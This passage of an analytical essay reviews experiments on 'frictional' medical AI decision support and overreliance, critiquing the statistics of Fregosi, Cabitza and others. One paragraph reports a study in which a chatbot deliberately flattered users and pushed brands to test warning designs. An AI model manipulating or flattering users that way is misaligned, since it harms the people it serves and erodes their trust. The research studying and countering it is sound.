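The group mainly wanted to know whether doctors would do worse without a verdict. It used a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method isn't worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Accuracy passed (p < .001). But with a wide margin, a method can pass despite a real drop in accuracy, and Fregosi's summary doesn't include the margin.

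Experienced doctors improved on complex cases (p = .045), while less experienced doctors' accuracy did not improve significantly. Fregosi reports a gain of 0.99 standard deviations for the experienced doctors (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 1.47). An interval that far from zero normally has a p-value well below .001, so the two figures probably come from different analyses. A p-value of .045 is also weak evidence when researchers have split the doctors by experience and the cases by difficulty, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive.

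The paper's abstract mentions "an overall accuracy increase of 0.24". This is more likely an effect size, or the gain in one subgroup, than an increase of 24 percentage points. An increase that large would mean about 69 more correct diagnoses out of 288, and the group would be unlikely to have led with a test of whether accuracy had fallen.

Confidence rose in complex cases (p = .034). Fregosi also writes that 57% of participants found the support useful, significantly more than half (p = .015). But 57% of 16 people is about nine, which is not significantly more than half. The p-value fits if the 57% refers to the 288 separate ratings.

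As in the pro-hoc study, the more experienced doctors were the ones who improved, and a second look could explain some or all of the gain. The AI again gave no verdict, so the study did not measure whether doctors accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The suggestion that judicial AI may reduce automation bias is therefore based only on the design.

### One advocate or two

A trial comparing this approach with ordinary AI advice would be more informative. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes one in progress. Medical students and clinicians diagnose ten cases adapted from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. For the first five, a simulated AI recommends one diagnosis and explains it. For the last five, participants see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. One system presents both arguments to some participants,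 chosen at random, while the rest see each argument presented by a separate system.

Fregosi expects two systems to seem more credible than a single system that contradicts itself, because two systems resemble two experts who disagree, while the single system may look incoherent. She also predicts that the single recommendation will produce more correct diagnoses, but that the competing arguments will produce a stronger sense of agency.

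The group wrote a scale of 22 statements to measure agency, the feeling that a decision is one's own. Nine concern the system's influence, seven ownership of the decision and six responsibility for it. One statement reads, "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own." One of the influence items says that the system's recommendations "made me question my own judgment or intuition several times". Agreement counts as a sign that the system steered or constrained the doctor, but frictional AI is supposed to make doctors question their own judgement, so a design that worked could score badly on this item.

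The authors admit that the fixed order is a weakness, because participants may learn or form habits in the first five cases that affect the last five. The fixed order also ties each case to one protocol, so if the last five cases are harder, competing arguments will look worse than they are. The comparison between one system and two avoids this problem, since both groups see the same cases.

Overreliance is also hard to measure in Fregosi's plan, which sets the accuracy of the single recommendations at 80%, or four right and one wrong. Each participant therefore has only one chance to accept a wrong recommendation, and it is the same case for everyone. With her target of at least 50 participants, the overreliance result could be based on about 50 answers to one question.

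Data collection was still under way in 2025, and the group does not appear to have published results since. Fregosi and Cabitza also seem not to have published results from an experiment they planned in 2024 in *A Frictional Design Approach*. Participants would first judge whether each of 30 social-media sentences was hate speech. One group would then see a verdict, and the other would see two opposing arguments. This design was cleaner because both groups would judge the same sentences and have a second look, so the researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of looking again.

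*CHORAL* (2026), a paper from outside Cabitza's group, has clinicians review a debate among several AI agents about a patient's outlook. The clinicians rated it significantly higher than a comparison version for helping them distinguish what to rely on from what to check. But these ratings are opinions about the support, and in the Cabitza group's studies with similar cases, such opinions were a poor guide to accuracy.

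### What radiologists thought of several hypotheses

Natali's thesis includes a study of whether radiologists would want this kind of help. Eleven radiologists in the Swiss canton of Ticino tried two prototypes, with ten MRI cases on each. One suggested a single diagnosis. The other offered three or four hypotheses, and when the radiologist selected one, it showed brief written evidence and example images.

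The radiologists then rated each prototype on eight aspects, such as usefulness and ease of use. Most ratings favoured the prototype with several hypotheses, but only the difference in "facilitating conditions" remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = .016). This aspect concerns how well a system would fit into their work and organisation. Its median rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The rise is odd because both prototypes were web pages with the same layout and neither was part of a hospital's systems, so the radiologists had to imagine the fit.

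The researchers did not evaluate diagnostic performance, so the study can't show whether several hypotheses lead to better diagnoses. They also did not measure how often participants accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice.

The comparison may also have put the single-answer prototype at an unnecessary disadvantage. Radiologists who disagreed with its suggestion had to supply their own diagnosis, so rejecting advice took more work than accepting it. This extra work is also a form of friction, but it comes at the point where friction is most likely to encourage overreliance.

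The two prototypes got the same median score for ease of use (4.2), so the extra hypotheses apparently didn't feel like a burden. In the interviews, some radiologists said that experts want speed while trainees need depth. Natali recommends letting users switch between a quick suggestion and a fuller list. But people in a hurry could switch the friction off, and they may be the ones most likely to accept a wrong answer.

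### Forcing people to think

The best-known experiment on this kind of friction, reported in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), predates the x-ray studies. In it, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

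The experiment had six conditions, and each participant could be assigned up to two of them. One had no AI. Two showed advice with an explanation straight away, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The other three used cognitive forcing: participants had to click to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first, as in a human-first protocol.

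The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | Explained advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

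Cognitive forcing significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant.

They did not compare how often people rejected right advice under each design, but their figures imply that cognitive forcing made this more common. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, yet accuracy over all questions rose by only one point. People must therefore have done about five points worse when the AI was right. People doubted wrong advice more than right advice, but right advice was three times as common, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out.

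People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. The paper's well-known trade-off between what works and what people like rests mainly on correlations showing that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

Fully correct answers to the questions where the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, but the second increase was not statistically significant. When only the choice of ingredient was counted, the two groups gained about equally.

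### Where friction failed or had side effects

Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The review covers explanations and other aids as well as friction, and 20 of the experiments used novices, so it is only a rough guide to how friction would affect doctors.

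A preregistered experiment from August 2026 tested whether friction helps people resist a manipulative chatbot. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them or pushed particular brands. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, watched the conversation and warned some participants when this happened, while others got a briefing beforehand. Half of these designs also required participants to write a response.

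Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. Plain warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study did not show that the extra effort helped or did harm.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured acceptance of bad advice but not rejection of good advice, so a warning that made people reject every suggestion would have looked just as successful. They also cite an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused.

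Friction can also change people's behavior on tasks where designers didn't add it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a language model's answer. In one group, people who had outscored the model on a topic in a short quiz had to click a second button, which reminded them of both scores. They looked at the model's answers less often, with no significant change in accuracy. But the group also looked less often in biology, where nobody had to click twice. The reminder may have lowered people's overall opinion of the model.

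The experiment recorded only final answers, so it didn't measure whether participants accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. It also can't separate the effect of an extra click from the effect of learning that the model had a lower score.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version replied only with questions. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six increased workload, time and the sense of owning the result, but the researchers did not measure acceptance of wrong advice or rejection of right advice. Their result is a caution for the judicial trial. If holding down four keys can make people feel that a text is more their own, a higher agency score needn't mean that a doctor has reasoned better. (The keys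 also made copying impractical, so people may simply have written more themselves.)

Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's may matter less than Cabitza's group hopes. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Everett and colleagues ran that year, in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

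### Telling doctors the odds after all

In their 2026 letter, Cabitza and Parimbelli recommend a different approach to overreliance. They want AI to supply cues they call "reliability metadata" instead of medical explanations. Some cues would describe the system in general (presumably with figures such as its overall accuracy), and others would describe the case at hand.

The reference cases requested in the letter continue the pro-hoc idea, but the calibrated confidence scores are harder to reconcile with "Never tell me the odds", which withheld the odds of a fracture. The scores give the odds that the AI is right, and for a yes-or-no question these also give the odds of a fracture. For example, a calibrated "fracture, 90%" means that the spine has a 90% chance of being broken.

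The main change is in the software's purpose. In the pro-hoc study it gave no advice, whereas the letter is about what should accompany advice, on the assumption that doctors will get it.

A calibrated score helps only if it varies with the case. Suppose an AI reads 100 x-rays and gets 80 right. If it gives every verdict a score of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing about which 20 are wrong. Now suppose it gives 50 verdicts a score of 96% and gets 48 of them right, and gives the other 50 a score of 64% and gets 32 right. It is still calibrated and still right 80 times, but 18 of its 20 errors are now in the half with the low scores, so the doctor knows which verdicts to check more carefully.

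There is some evidence that such scores work. Fregosi reports an experiment by the group in which calibrated scores improved accuracy and made people less likely to accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Badly calibrated scores led people to make these errors. Her summary gives no figures for these effects. But in the 2021 meal experiment, adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference.

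Cues can also make doctors too trusting. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) covers 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they accepted right advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but they also accepted wrong advice 65% of the time, up from 8%. The researchers did not assign the support at random, so persuasive answers may have made the sources look better. Still, a reference attached to advice can work like a post-hoc explanation and make a wrong answer more convincing.

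Showing the odds only after the doctor has recorded a judgement could ease the conflict between friction and odds. A doctor who has recorded "no fracture" and then sees "fracture, 64%" would have good reason to look again without simply giving in. A score of 96% is harder to reconcile with friction because, if it is well calibrated, the doctor will usually do best to accept the verdict and will have little reason to study the reference cases. Over the years, that could erode the skill Cabitza wants friction to protect.
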